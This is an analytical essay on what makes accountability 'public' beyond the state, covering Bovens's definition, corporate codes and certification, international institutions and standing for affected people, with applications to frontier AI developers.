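# What Makes an Accountability Mechanism Public at the Global Level

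## What accountability is and what the word "public" adds

Accountability is a relation in which a power-holder must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and attach consequences. The power-holder may be a person, a government department, a company or an international organisation. The forum is the person or body that receives and judges the account, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or sometimes the general public. Public accountability is a narrower and more disputed idea. Its standard examples involve ministers and civil servants, who work inside a state that has courts, elections and a press. Many power-holders now affect people far outside any one state, and political theorists disagree about whether any form of public accountability can apply to them. The companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence are a recent example of such power-holders.

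The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England ordered the property holders of his realm to give a count of what they possessed, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. Bovens (2005) points out in *Public Accountability* that this relation has since reversed, and citizens now demand accounts from their rulers.

### Bovens's definition

The most widely used modern definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can pose questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, which critics often accused of an "accountability deficit" without an agreed way to identify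 one. He wanted a definition that would let researchers establish whether accountability exists in a given case before they assess how good it is. His definition excludes the looser usage, in which an "accountable" official is simply a fair, responsive or competent one.

A minister who answers to parliament shows how the parts of accountability fit together. Suppose a Dutch minister's department has spent far more on a railway line than parliament approved. The minister's duty to report exists before anyone complains. It rests on the constitution, a Parliamentary Inquiry Act, the rules of procedure of the two houses and some unwritten rules, according to *Analysing and Assessing Public Accountability* (Bovens 2006), a longer, earlier version of the same work. The minister sends parliament the figures and, since something has gone wrong, must also explain why the estimate failed and who knew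 about it. A brochure on the benefits of rail travel would not meet this duty. Only posting the figures on a website would not meet it either, because no particular forum would have to examine them.

Members of parliament now question the minister. They can dispute the figures or accept them and argue that the spending was still wrong, and they can open an inquiry if the answers do not satisfy them. Parliament then passes judgment, and may accept the explanation or condemn the way the minister handled the project. Condemnation can lead to a call for resignation, and parliament may also block or amend the minister's next proposals. Bovens also counts informal consequences, such as the ordeal of explaining oneself in front of television cameras and the damage bad publicity does to a career.

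The minister did not lay the track personally. Voters delegate power to members of parliament, who delegate much of it to ministers, who delegate to civil servants, and each gives an account to whoever delegated the power. The minister is therefore a forum to which civil servants answer and a power-holder who answers to parliament. An audit office outside this chain may discover the overspending, but it usually has no power to correct it, so parliament has to press the minister, who presses the agency. Bovens accepts this division of labour, so a body that only investigates can still be part of an accountability relation if another body will act on its findings.

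Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens argues that the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from giving out information without commitment. He requires only the possibility, so a minister whom parliament clears has still gone through the whole accountability process. He also prefers "consequences" to "sanctions", because many ombudsmen (officials who investigate complaints against government) cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress, and because some forums reward good conduct.

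Robert Keohane, an American scholar of international relations, argues in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* (2003) that every satisfactory definition of accountability includes both information and sanctions. His extreme example is Stalin, who was on paper an agent of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet Union's legislature. The legislature had the formal right to demand an account from him but no power to sanction him, and a member who demanded one would soon have been killed.

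Bovens's definition allows the obligation to give an account to be informal or even self-imposed, as with voluntary audits, which matters for companies. But he also says that the power-holder must feel obliged to come forward and must not be free to give whatever account it likes. A voluntary undertaking therefore meets his definition only if it binds the power-holder once made, and that has to be checked case by case.

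Koenig-Archibugi (2016), in *Accountability*, proposes adding the condition that both sides know in advance the standards by which the forum will judge. Without such standards, accountability starts to become arbitrary punishment. Bovens recounts a British case that shows why this condition matters. Derek Lewis, the head of the prison service, had met almost all the targets in his contract but lost his post after a politically embarrassing escape by IRA prisoners. He had a forum and faced consequences, but the standard that decided his case seems to have been set only after the escape.

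The core of the definition has fair support. Bovens, Schillemans and Goodin (2014), in *Public Accountability*, report that about 40 percent of recent papers on the subject use formal definitions compatible with a minimal version of it, in which someone answers after the fact, with consequences, to another who has a legitimate claim. Quite a few other authors give no formal definition.

### Internal and external accountability

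Nothing so far settles who the forum should be. Keohane (2006), in *Accountability in World Politics*, distinguishes two answers. Internal accountability is owed to those who delegated power to the organisation and whom it depends on for money or legitimacy, while external accountability is owed to the people its actions affect.

For the Dutch minister, internal and external accountability hardly differ, because most of the people who pay for the railway and wait for its trains also elected the parliament. Keohane uses the World Bank, which finances development projects in poorer countries, to show how the two can diverge. The Bank is accountable to its shareholders, which are states, and chiefly to the rich ones, but not to the poor farmers who live with the results of its policies. If the whole world were one liberal democracy and the Bank one of its agencies, the farmers could vote for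 a government with a different policy for the Bank, and internal and external accountability would be "fused". The fusion is imperfect even in a real democracy, where a foreign resident may pay taxes without having a vote, but it is close enough that theorists of domestic government could long treat the two as one.

Grant and Keohane, in a 2005 article on abuses of power in world politics, make a related distinction between a delegation model, in which those who entrusted the power judge its use, and a participation model, in which those affected by it do. Koenig-Archibugi explains that an election in a democratic state satisfies both models, but that they conflict in an international organisation, because giving the largest shareholder the greatest say is defensible under the delegation model and very hard to defend under the participation model.

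A company's managers answer to its board, and the board answers to shareholders. People who live beside a factory it runs in another country appoint neither the managers nor the board, but they may still have some influence through the company's customers, investors and reputation. Grant and Keohane list the market and reputation as the main constraints on firms, and judge them stronger for well-known consumer brands than for little-known firms.

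A democratic state that acts abroad is in a similar position, even if its institutions at home are good. Keohane (2002), in *Commentary on the Democratic Accountability of Non-Governmental Organizations*, wrote that the United States, when it operates abroad, "is not very accountable to anyone". It had refused to pay its United Nations dues for over a decade and had ignored resolutions of the General Assembly, which did some damage to its reputation but little to its effectiveness. American voters can punish a president for a foreign policy, but they are mostly not the people it affects.

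Strong internal accountability can even make matters worse for outsiders. Keohane's example is a campaign against fur sealing that the environmental organisation Greenpeace first promoted. Such groups answer to their members, who are usually well-off people in rich countries, and have a reason to please them with symbolic victories. The campaign damaged the livelihoods of indigenous hunting communities in the Arctic, who had no comparable way to hold Greenpeace to account. Keohane therefore thinks the complaint "they are unaccountable" is often misdirected. The World Bank, for example, is accountable to the states that fund it, but its critics dispute whether those states are the right ones for it to answer to.

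### What "public" can describe

If accountability always has a power-holder, a forum, an account and a verdict, "public" can describe any of them. The table lists four possibilities and shows whether Bovens, in his several works on the subject, names each as a meaning of the word.

| What "public" describes | A public example | A non-public example | Does Bovens name it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the account | Voters at an election | A company's board | Not as a separate meaning, though he allows the general public as a forum |
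| How openly the power-holder gives it | A televised committee hearing | A confidential report to a superior | Yes |
| What kind of power is at issue | Spending tax revenue | Running a family shop | Yes |
| Whose authority backs the verdict | A fine from a court | A reprimand from a trade association | No |

Bovens consistently ties public accountability to openness. His 2005 chapter puts first the requirement that citizens at least have access to the account-giving. The 2006 paper extends openness to the whole process, so that outsiders can see the information, follow the debate and learn the verdict. Openness makes accountability public, but accountability itself does not require it. The seven elements that Bovens lists in 2007 as necessary for accountability do not include openness, and a confidential account to a supervisor can satisfy all of them.

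Bovens's position changes on the kind of power at issue. In 2005 he used "public" to mean the public sector and set aside the managers of purely private entities. A year later he wrote of the public domain, which can include private bodies that exercise public privileges or receive public funds. He also described public accountability as an account given with a view to citizens' judgement, which is close to treating the public as the recipient of the account. By 2014, Bovens and colleagues instead wrote of an account given with a view to the public interest or public responsibilities, and listed this as a third meaning of "public" alongside openness and subject matter. This third meaning concerns the standard of judgement, which the table leaves out, and an expert panel could apply such a standard without citizens taking part.

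Bovens does not include the authority behind a judgement among his meanings of "public". He treats courts and parliaments as types of forum with formal powers, but he does not say that accountability becomes more public when a state backs the judgement. The claim that only the law can make a company publicly accountable therefore goes beyond his account and needs a separate argument.

A mechanism can be public in one of these senses and not in another. A parliamentary committee that questions an intelligence service behind closed doors deals with state power and acts with a state's authority, but the public hears almost nothing. A newspaper's investigation of a chemical company is open to every reader but has no official authority. Calling either one simply "public" or "not public" hides what people disagree about.

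### Frontier AI developers and the three marks

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions across many subjects. It decides what to train, which dangerous abilities to test for, which requests the model should refuse, and when to release it and to whom. The same model may then serve customers in many countries. Someone in one country can use it to defraud a person in another, and the victim may not be a shareholder or customer of the developer, or a voter in the state where it has its headquarters. The victim's government may have no law on such models. It may also lack the capacity to carry out and enforce its decisions against a company with no staff or property on its territory. In such a country, the developer is accountable to nobody for the effects of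 its decisions.

MacDonald (2018), in *Accountability in Global Economic Governance*, traces this pattern to before AI, through earlier writing on globalisation in which theorists argued that transnational companies, among others, could shape decisions that national electorates supposedly controlled. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the sequence of informing, discussing and sanctioning to AI itself and concludes that neither market pressure nor law is strong enough to make today's AI products reliably accountable. He contrasts AI with other industries, where buyers would refuse a Wi-Fi device that worked with only some equipment and the law requires car inspections. His conclusion is about AI products in general and doesn't settle how well particular laws hold particular developers accountable. Kun sometimes treats the AI system as the party that must answer, but for most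 purposes the developer is the better candidate, since it can give reasons for its decisions, pay a fine and withdraw a model.

It is not entirely clear whether a developer's power is "public" in Bovens's sense. The 2005 version would not have covered a purely private company. The later versions include private bodies with public money or public privileges, which fits a developer working under government contract better than one funded by subscriptions and investment. To include all developers, one has to rely on the broader phrase "matters of public concern" and argue from the effects of their power, whatever its legal form.

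One proposal is that the word "public" also requires universality, enforceability and public visibility. Universality means the mechanism covers every power-holder in its field and answers to everyone they affect. Enforceability means someone other than the power-holder can impose a consequence that the power-holder cannot simply decline. Public visibility means anyone can see the account and the judgement on it.

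The minister before parliament comes close to having all three marks, at least within the country's borders, and a familiar objection to global accountability is that it lacks universality and enforceability. But the test's resemblance to a national parliament is also a reason to be cautious about it. The marks may belong to public accountability everywhere, or only to the form it takes inside a well-functioning state. In the second case, a global arrangement could lack them and still count as public accountability.

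## The dispute over civil society, companies and a global public

The idea that companies can be publicly accountable without a world state owes much to the international relations scholar John Ruggie. In *Reconstituting the Global Public Domain*, Ruggie (2004) argued that campaigning groups had introduced "elements of public accountability" into the dealings of transnational firms. Eriksen and Sending (2013), in *There is no global public*, rejected this use of the word "public". They argued that such arrangements cover only some of the firms in a field, that nobody has the power to enforce them, and that they are public only in the sense of being visible.

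### How campaigns led to reporting and audits

Ruggie begins with an older international order in which "public" meant whatever belonged to states. Governments made the rules and were bound by them, and the only recognized public interest was the compromise they reached among their national interests. Transnational firms, which numbered about 63,000 by the early 2000s and had more than 800,000 subsidiaries, did not fit this order. Ruggie argues that these firms had built a new layer of cross-border dealings, and that governments had not simply handed powers over to them. The firms ran these dealings faster than governments could follow, though they still relied on states to license them and protect their property.

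Trade and investment agreements gave companies more rights, and campaigning groups demanted matching duties. The best-known fight was over the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, which governments negotiated in the 1990s at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states. Opponents argued that it would let companies treat environmental and labour standards as expropriation and claim compensation. A coalition of more than 600 organisations in 70 countries formed very quickly on the web, and governments dropped the treaty. Ruggie acknowledges that activist pressure was not the only cause. Blocking a treaty also does not make a company explain its conduct.

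The accountability mechanisms came out of scandals, such as Shell's conduct in Nigeria, working conditions at Nike's suppliers in Indonesia and the disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal. Companies first responded by writing their own codes of conduct. Later codes covered whole industries or were drafted with outside groups. Commercial firms and non-profit bodies began to audit compliance, and the Global Reporting Initiative, a Dutch non-governmental organisation, tried to make social and environmental reports as standardised as financial ones. Certification bodies went further and checked products such as timber, coffee and diamonds at every stage from source to shop.

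Most parts of Bovens's definition are present here, and the code is the standard set in advance that Koenig-Archibugi would add. Auditors and campaigners judge the company's report, and customers or investors may act on what they learn. Ruggie describes a growing acceptance that firms should answer to their shareholders and also to the people their decisions affect, which is external accountability in Keohane's sense.

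Ruggie's account of Coca-Cola shows how such pressure works and what its limits are. Activists singled the company out at an AIDS conference in Barcelona in 2002, and it later agreed to provide anti-retroviral treatment to its staff and to the employees of its independent bottlers across Africa. Coca-Cola had no particular connection to the disease, but activists chose it because it had a vulnerable global brand and one of the largest distribution networks on the continent. As Grant and Keohane observed, reputation constrains little-known firms much less.

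Governments entered later, as what Ruggie calls "downstream codifiers". Belgium, France, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom had begun to encourage or require some non-financial reporting. A legal duty also reaches firms that ignored the voluntary schemes. But it makes credit harder to assign, because campaigners may have invented the standard while the power to impose it on a reluctant firm still comes from a state.

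Ruggie acknowledges that these arrangements had limited reach and that "very few such arrangements involve truly binding commitments." There were exceptions in the courts, including a Californian lawsuit over what Nike had said about its suppliers. The largest voluntary scheme was the UN Global Compact, which Ruggie had helped to design while working for Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General. Its members undertook to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and to report their progress publicly. It grew from 50 companies in 2000 to nearly 1,700 in 2004. Even if every member had been a transnational firm, that would have been less than 3 percent of such firms. Half of the participants told the consultancy McKinsey that they had changed their policies to fit the principles, but a company's report of a new policy is weak evidence of how it behaves.

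Critics called the Compact "bluewash", meaning that firms used the blue of the UN flag for publicity. Ruggie answers that some members surely were free riders, but that it would be just as surprising if all of them were, and that the critics should bear some of the burden of proof. This is only partly convincing, since he also says that the research needed for a full assessment had not been done. He is more convincing against the complaint that voluntary schemes crowd out regulation. Binding global rules on companies had little chance at the time, and firms that already meet a standard may come to want a law that holds their competitors to it.

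Ruggie infers from this that a "global public domain" exists. He means an institutionalised arena in which states, companies and campaigners argue about and act on global public goods, such as a stable climate. He calls it thinner, more partial and more fragile than a public domain inside a state, and he does not claim that it replaces states.

### Accountability plus capacity

Eriksen and Sending use a more demanding analytical definition, under which a public institution combines accountability with capacity. It must answer to the people it governs and be able to carry out and enforce its decisions. The space it governs must also match the space it answers to. A city council that set rules for one district but answered only to voters in another would fail this condition, even if its elections were honest.

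They ask for both accountability and capacity because of their idea of what a public is. *Publics in Global Politics* (Mende and Müller, 2023) quotes their description of it as a "collective entity of self-determination and decision-making". People do not determine their own affairs if nobody can carry out their decisions, or if a powerful body carries out decisions for which it answers to somebody else.

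Capacity is a property of an institution, while the related term enforceability describes a mechanism for holding a power-holder to account. A court with bailiffs and the power to seize assets has capacity, which makes its verdict against a company enforceable. If an auditor lacks such powers, the company can ignore even a damning report.

Timber certification illustrates the objection to Ruggie. A logging company that sells to European furniture shops may join a scheme because its customers ask for the label. A competitor whose buyers do not care has no reason to join, so the scheme is not universal within its field. The certified company can also leave if the standard becomes too expensive. People who live beside the forest can read the audit online, but this gives them no power over the company or the auditor. Ruggie could accept all of this and still say that the residents are better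 off than when no audit existed, because he claimed only that elements of public accountability were present, while Eriksen and Sending are asking for full public accountability.

Eriksen and Sending's argument also weakens the case for states as the obvious remedy. They argue that a state is universal at home, where it governs and answers to everyone in its territory, but particularistic abroad, where it answers mainly to its own population and represents one constituency among many. They conclude that scholars have overstated the difference between public and private participants in global governance. Keohane had already complained of such particularism in the conduct of the United States abroad, and Ruggie's article gives another example, President George W. Bush's rejection of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases.

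The argument about particularism shows that a government's position at an international meeting should not automatically be trusted as the voice of the public. But governments and companies still hold different kinds of power, because a state can make binding law for its own territory, including for the companies in it, and a company cannot do the same to a state.

### Four international institutions

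If neither firms nor states qualify as public actors at the global level, international institutions are the remaining candidates. Eriksen and Sending examine four of them.

Almost every state belongs to the United Nations General Assembly, and each has one vote, so the Assembly answers to nearly the whole world. But it lacks capacity, because its resolutions are mostly recommendations. Ruggie notes that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 had only the legal force of such a resolution, and that the more robust human rights covenants did not enter into force until 1976. The Assembly's accountability is also weaker than its membership suggests, because delegates answer to governments, some of which do not answer to their own people.

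The Security Council can bind all UN members, impose sanctions and authorise the use of force, though it depends on states to supply the soldiers. But only fifteen states sit on it at a time, and each of the five permanent members can veto a decision. The Council therefore governs nearly the whole world while answering to a small part of it. For example, a government may freeze a person's assets on the Council's orders even if that person's own state had no seat when the Council decided.

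The International Criminal Court tries individuals for crimes such as genocide and war crimes. States join it by ratifying its statute. It can also try a national of a state that never joined, if the alleged crime took place on the territory of a member and national courts have failed to act. Ruggie welcomed this rule as a significant step toward universal jurisdiction. Eriksen and Sending consider it a defect, because it gives the court authority over people whose states have no part in running it and to whom the court is not accountable. The court's capacity is also limited because it has no police and relies on states to make arrests.

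The World Trade Organization (WTO) looks stronger, because its members have accepted a procedure that ends in binding rulings. But a powerful member can keep a policy after losing, as the European Union did in the dispute over beef hormones. The United States and Canada challenged the EU's ban on imports of beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and in 1998 the WTO's judges found that the EU had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. The EU kept the ban. The WTO then authorised the two countries to impose retaliatory tariffs on European goods, which the EU put up with for years. Trade lawyers have disputed whether a ruling obliges the losing member to change its law or lets it "buy out" the obligation by accepting retaliation.

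Whether the beef case counts as a failure depends on what enforcement is meant to achieve. The EU could not refuse the tariffs, so it suffered a consequence, and Bovens's definition of accountability requires only that consequences be possible. But the WTO could not make the EU comply, and Eriksen and Sending's concept of capacity includes the ability to carry out decisions. The remedy is also weaker for small countries. If one had won the same case, European exporters would barely have noticed its tariffs. The procedure has weakened since 2013 because the United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeal body, which lost its quorum in December 2019.

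In *There is no global public*, Eriksen and Sending find that none of the four institutions they examined meets the definition. They say that the required combination of accountability and capacity could in principle exist at the global level, so their finding would change if a better institution appeared.

### "Public" as a claim to legitimacy

Eriksen and Sending separate this analytical use of "public" from its use in politics. States, international organisations, charities and companies all claim to act for everyone, because the claim makes their power easier to accept. Mende and Müller point out that the idea of a global public therefore matters in practice even to scholars who deny that such a public exists. Eriksen and Sending think the claim can do harm by concealing the particular interests behind a policy, which makes a real global public harder to build.

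Frontier AI developers offer recent examples. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic present artificial general intelligence as so important to civilisation that developing it justifies private authority over its governance. It contrasts these firms, which have duties to their investors, with states that built national visions around technology, such as South Korea with nuclear energy. It credits the states with formal accountability and democratic legitimacy. That is too generous to South Korea, which began its nuclear power programme under authoritarian rule. The point about the companies still holds, because a developer's claim to speak for humanity does not give people any right to question or remove its managers.

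*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the rules that technology companies set. Developers publish "constitutions" for their models, which shape what people around the world can say and find out through those models. The paper calls the result "de facto public authority without the ordinary pathways of public authorization". It calls for binding legal limits on the companies' rulebooks and ways for affected people to contest them. Eriksen and Sending's definition supports the complaint but suggests a different label, because on their account large effects do not make power public. By that definition, a developer with a constitution is a private power-holder that uses a public form.

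Governments also claim to speak for a global public. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes that states still use the language of public authority while private firms increasingly make the most consequential decisions about frontier AI. In the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement, states only "call on" technology companies to respect international human rights. They do so in the name of the international community, but the agreement sets no penalty for companies that fail to comply.

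Claims to serve the public can also expose companies to criticism. Ruggie notes that companies can violate their own proclaimed standards even when they break no local law, and this gives critics something definite to hold against them. A developer that promises to put safety before profit is easier to criticise than one that promises nothing, though critics may not be able to impose any consequence. Eriksen and Sending's account is therefore too one-sided if it treats the claim purely as a disguise.

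### Replies to the denial of a global public

In *A matter of perspective*, the German legal scholar Matthias Goldmann (2016) calls the conclusion that no legitimate global public actor exists unsatisfactory, because many international institutions claim to promote public interests and because public opinion around the world calls for effective international regulation. Neither reason is a strong reply, since Eriksen and Sending already explain why institutions make such claims, and a demand for a public institution does not show that one exists.

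Goldmann's alternative definition is more useful. On his view, authority is public for an observer if the body using it can reasonably claim a mandate from a community to which the observer belongs, directly or through a member such as a state. Otherwise it is private for that observer. An OECD decision is therefore public authority for people in its member states and private for everyone else. Outsiders cannot demand a democratic say in the decision merely because it affects their trade. If the effects on them become severe, as he thinks they did with the OECD's policy on tax havens, either a competent public authority must regulate the decision or a more inclusive institution must take it over.

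Under Eriksen and Sending's definition, a mismatch of spaces prevents an institution from being public, whereas Goldmann uses the matching of spaces to set the limits of the group towards which the institution is public. He refuses to define that group as everyone affected, because a single act may slightly affect countless people and the next act will affect a different set. The people a decision happens to affect also do not form a community that can deliberate and decide together. This is a serious objection to any proposal that a company should answer to everyone it affects, because somebody would have to redraw the group's boundary for each decision.

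Goldmann also distinguishes being public from being legitimate. In his view, the Security Council exercises public authority when it lists terrorism suspects, though it may do so illegitimately. He warns against definitions that withhold the word "public" from bodies that behave badly, because people can demand that a public body be representative and open and protect rights. He directs this warning at two other legal scholars, Benedict Kingsbury and Megan Donaldson, but it also applies to Eriksen and Sending. If the Council is not a public body because it answers to too few people, its critics lose an argument that it ought to answer to more. Eriksen and Sending could reasonably reply that calling the Council public makes it seem better than it is.

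Mende and Müller distinguish four meanings of "public" instead of asking whether "a" global public exists. An audience is a group that pays attention to the same event. In a public sphere, people argue about an issue. Public institutions act on behalf of a group and manage its common affairs, and public interests are the aims the group supposedly shares. They read Eriksen and Sending as denying that a global public exists as an institution. Ruggie's public domain is closer to a public sphere, where campaigners and companies argue about what companies owe to others.

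Part of the dispute is therefore resolved, because a worldwide argument about Nike's suppliers can exist without a worldwide institution that governs Nike. Herborth (2023), in *Subaltern Counterpublics in Global Politics*, adds that theorists have usually tied publics to consensus or to the conditions for unified decision-making. People who keep disagreeing about a company may still be a public. The remaining disagreement is about accountability, which requires consequences. Ruggie says that civil society gave companies some accountability as well as a debate. More definitions will not settle how far argument alone can bring about consequences, because that is an empirical question.

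### Threshold or scale

This assessment is the report's own, though it uses some material from the published replies. Eriksen and Sending's definition leaves it unclear whether an institution must pass a threshold or can be public to a degree. Accountability and capacity both come in degrees. Many governments cannot collect their taxes or police their whole territory, and every government binds some people who cannot vote. Goldmann concedes that the traditional picture of the state always contained some fiction and worked because voters and affected people were "by and large" the same. If the test required full capacity and a perfect match between voters and affected people, no state would pass it, and the lack of a global public would be unremarkable.

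A scale avoids this problem and makes sense of Ruggie's "elements", but it can overrate weak institutions. Suppose one scores an institution from 0 to 1 on the match between the people it governs and the people it answers to, and does the same for its capacity. The General Assembly might get 0.9 for the match and 0.1 for capacity, the Security Council 0.2 and 0.7, and a well-run state 0.9 and 0.8. These figures are guesses, used only to show how the method of combining them affects the result. Averaging them gives the Assembly 0.5, the Council 0.45 and the state 0.85, which puts the Assembly more than halfway to the state. Multiplying them gives 0.09, 0.14 and 0.72. Multiplication fits the definition better, because neither quality can make up for a lack of the other. It also implies that a weak institution gains most from improving the quality it lacks, so more publicity would do little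 for a certification scheme that everyone can already inspect and any firm can leave.

The objection that the International Criminal Court is not public because it binds outsiders should apply equally to national courts. If a Brazilian tourist injures someone while driving drunk in Norway, a Norwegian court may imprison her, although neither she nor Brazil had any say in Norwegian law. Few people would conclude that the Norwegian court is not a public institution. The International Criminal Court's authority over nationals of non-members rests on the same ground, that the alleged crime took place on the territory of a state that had accepted the law.

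One reply to the comparison is that the tourist chose to enter Norway, but an officer who orders an attack across a border also chose to act there, and a conscript may have had no choice at all. A better reply is that visitors are a small part of the people Norway governs, while the states outside the Criminal Court include the United States, China, Russia and India. This has some force, but it treats the matching of spaces as a question of proportion, and so concedes that matching is a matter of degree. One could also apply Goldmann's definition consistently and accept that Norwegian authority is private from the tourist's point of view, though Goldmann is visibly uneasy about reaching a similar result for immigrants. The court's dependence on states for arrests is the better objection, because the comparison with Norway, which has its own police, does not answer it.

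A state that imposes rules on a foreign AI developer selling to its residents binds a firm whose owners and managers may have no vote there, much as Norway binds the tourist. The lack of a vote alone does not stop the state's law from being a form of public accountability. The mismatch between who decides and who is affected is much larger on the developer's side, and the state's law can correct it only for the state's own residents.

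## Universality: who must answer, and to whom

A state's AI law can bind every developer that sells there and still do nothing for people elsewhere. Whether such a law is universal depends on what "universal" means. It could mean coverage, where the mechanism applies to every power-holder in the field. It could mean standing, where everyone the power-holders affect can demand an account. It could also mean equal rules, where the same rule applies to all.

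A timber-certification scheme lacks coverage if logging companies can ignore it. The UN Security Council has coverage, but most people affected by its decisions have no standing to question it.

In a hypothetical case, three companies build all of the world's frontier AI models and sell them in the same ten countries. One of the models has 10 million users in each country. In two of the countries, binding rules require a developer to explain any serious incident to a regulator, which can fine the developer, and allow any resident harmed by a model to demand an inquiry. The other eight have no law on AI.

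The two laws cover all three developers because all three sell in the two countries that passed them. But 80 million of the model's 100 million users live in the other eight countries and cannot demand an inquiry. Neither can people in those eight countries who have never used the model but lost money to a fraudster who did. The rules are equal if the two laws match and neither contains exemptions. The table compares these laws with two other invented arrangements.

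| Invented mechanism | Does it cover every developer? | Can everyone affected demand an account? | Do the same rules apply to all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching laws in two of the ten countries | Yes | No, only residents of the two countries | Yes |
| A complaints office that one developer opens to the whole world | No, only one of the three | Only people whom that developer's model affects | No, the other two developers have no such duty |
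| A ten-country treaty that exempts one country's own developer from fines | Yes, all three must explain incidents | Yes | No |

The developer may find it cheaper to sell one version that satisfies both laws than to maintain two. Users in the other eight countries would then get much of the same protection, but the developer could withdraw it at any time without owing them an explanation.

Rules can be equal even if they give developers different duties. A law that demands more testing of more capable models is equal in this sense because it applies one formula to every developer, whereas a law that fines only foreign developers is unequal. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, argue that accountability can be both effective and widely accepted as legitimate only if sanctions fall fairly consistently on everyone who violates the standards. Legislators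 can secure coverage and equal rules by writing them into a law, if they have the power to pass and enforce it. Standing is harder to secure because it depends on who is entitled to judge a company.

### Who may judge a company

In Grant and Keohane's participation model, the people affected by power judge its use. The model is based on the ideas that people know their own interests best and care about them most, and that, as equals, they should each have an equal say in decisions they must make together. In the delegation model, those who entrusted the power judge its use. This model is based on consent, so power is legitimate only if somebody authorised it, and only while it serves the purpose they authorised it for.

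Grant and Keohane divide each model again, according to whether the power-holder is an instrument that carries out instructions or an authority that uses its own judgement.

| How people regard the power-holder | Participation: those affected judge | Delegation: those who entrusted the power judge |
|---|---|---|
| As an instrument | Direct democracy: it does what the people told it to do | Principal–agent: it acts faithfully for those who empowered it |
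| As an authority with discretion | Populist: the people approve of the results and grant it further powers | Trustee: it faithfully performs the duties of its office |

The table was designed for nation-states, but it also distinguishes views about companies. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model that would speed up drug research but also help people make poisons. Under direct democracy, the people affected would decide, and the company would carry out their decision. Under the populist version, the company would decide, then gain or lose powers depending on whether the public liked the outcome. Under the principal–agent version, managers should do what the shareholders want, so a manager who delays a profitable release against their wishes has failed them.

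The trustee version gives managers more discretion. Grant and Keohane's example is a judge, whose duties include refusing to bend the law for the people who appointed them. If a developer's charter says its purpose is to benefit humanity, its managers could likewise defy the shareholders and defend the delay as faithful to that purpose. But only those who entrusted the power may judge a trustee. The founders and investors who adopted the charter could complain that the managers had betrayed it, while a person harmed by the developer's model would have no such right merely because the charter mentions humanity.

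The delegation model therefore does little for outsiders. Grant and Keohane point out that no body even remotely representative of the world's population authorised multinational firms to act, so anyone who thinks only delegated power must be accountable will overlook these firms. Shareholders delegate power to managers, but both want profit, so shareholders have little reason to object when the firm gains at other people's expense. The state that charters a company can supervise it on behalf of its own citizens, but people elsewhere have to rely on the participation model, which requires a way to identify who is affected.

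### The difficulty of "everyone affected"

The idea that affected people deserve a hearing is much older than the debate about globalisation. In *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance*, Richard Stewart (2014), an American scholar of administrative law, traces it to a Roman maxim that everyone affected should be heard and agree. He writes that the maxim applied when one ward had several guardians or one piece of property had several owners. Medieval England extended it to church offices and the government of the realm. Members of the community still had to receive notice and a chance to take part, but their consent was no longer required.

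The decisions of a global company or regulator affect an indefinite number of people, whereas a ward has a known number of guardians. Grant and Keohane observe that if being affected by a decision gave people a right to take part in it, anyone who buys petrol could join the deliberations of OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting states, and anyone who pays interest could attend meetings of the US Federal Reserve. Stewart adds that the groups with a stake vary widely between regulators and programmes.

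In a democracy, the law mostly settles who must answer to whom, because the people affected are roughly those who must obey it. Grant and Keohane argue that the world has no equivalent public, either in law or in how people think of themselves. They cite a survey of 70 countries in the 1990s in which only 15 percent of respondents identified mainly with their continent or the world. That figure is old, and it counts against a world parliament more than against a complaints procedure, since a Kenyan who identifies mainly with Kenya may still want to know why a foreign company's model gave her dangerous medical advice.

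The OPEC example is also about a right to take part in decisions, which is stronger than standing. Grant and Keohane themselves define accountability as operating after the fact, so a motorist with no seat at OPEC could still be entitled to ask why it cut production. Affected people are also often easier to identify after a decision, because someone who has lost her savings can come forward and show the loss.

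This solution fails when the victim cannot trace the harm, for example when a bank rejects a loan application without mentioning that it used an AI model. It also fails when the harm is so large that an explanation afterwards is of little use. People have good reason to want a say before the release of a model that might help someone cause an epidemic, and the problem of numbers is then as serious as before.

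Stewart asks how badly a decision affects someone and whether the relevant rules protect against that kind of loss. People who lose their homes to a dam or cannot afford an essential medicine have an overwhelming claim, while people affected only trivially have none. Effects that are small for each person but large in total fall in between. Even a ruinous loss may not count if the rules do not protect against it. The WTO may ignore a firm that fails because trade brought in cheaper competitors, since the organisation exists to promote trade and market rules do not protect firms from competition.

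The WTO example suggests that a translator who loses her job to an AI model has a weaker claim on its developer than a person whom the model defames. But market rules are easier to defend where a state offers unemployment benefits and retraining, and Stewart notes that no global system compensates the losers. The case for ignoring the translator's loss is therefore weaker in a poor country than in a rich one. Stewart doesn't think a formula can settle such questions and would decide them case by case, much as national courts decide who may challenge a government agency. This is workable where a court or similar body can make the judgement, but most people affected by frontier AI have no such body with power over the developer.

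### Why global regulators overlook weaker groups

Even people who are easy to identify may not get a hearing. Stewart cites the roughly eight thousand Haitians who died of cholera after UN peacekeepers brought the disease to the country through poor sanitation. The UN denied compensation. He calls this kind of treatment "disregard", which means that a decision-maker fails to adequately consider people it significantly affects and so harms them without justification. Typical signs are that the decision-maker does not collect information about these people, let them submit evidence or mention their interests when it explains its decisions.

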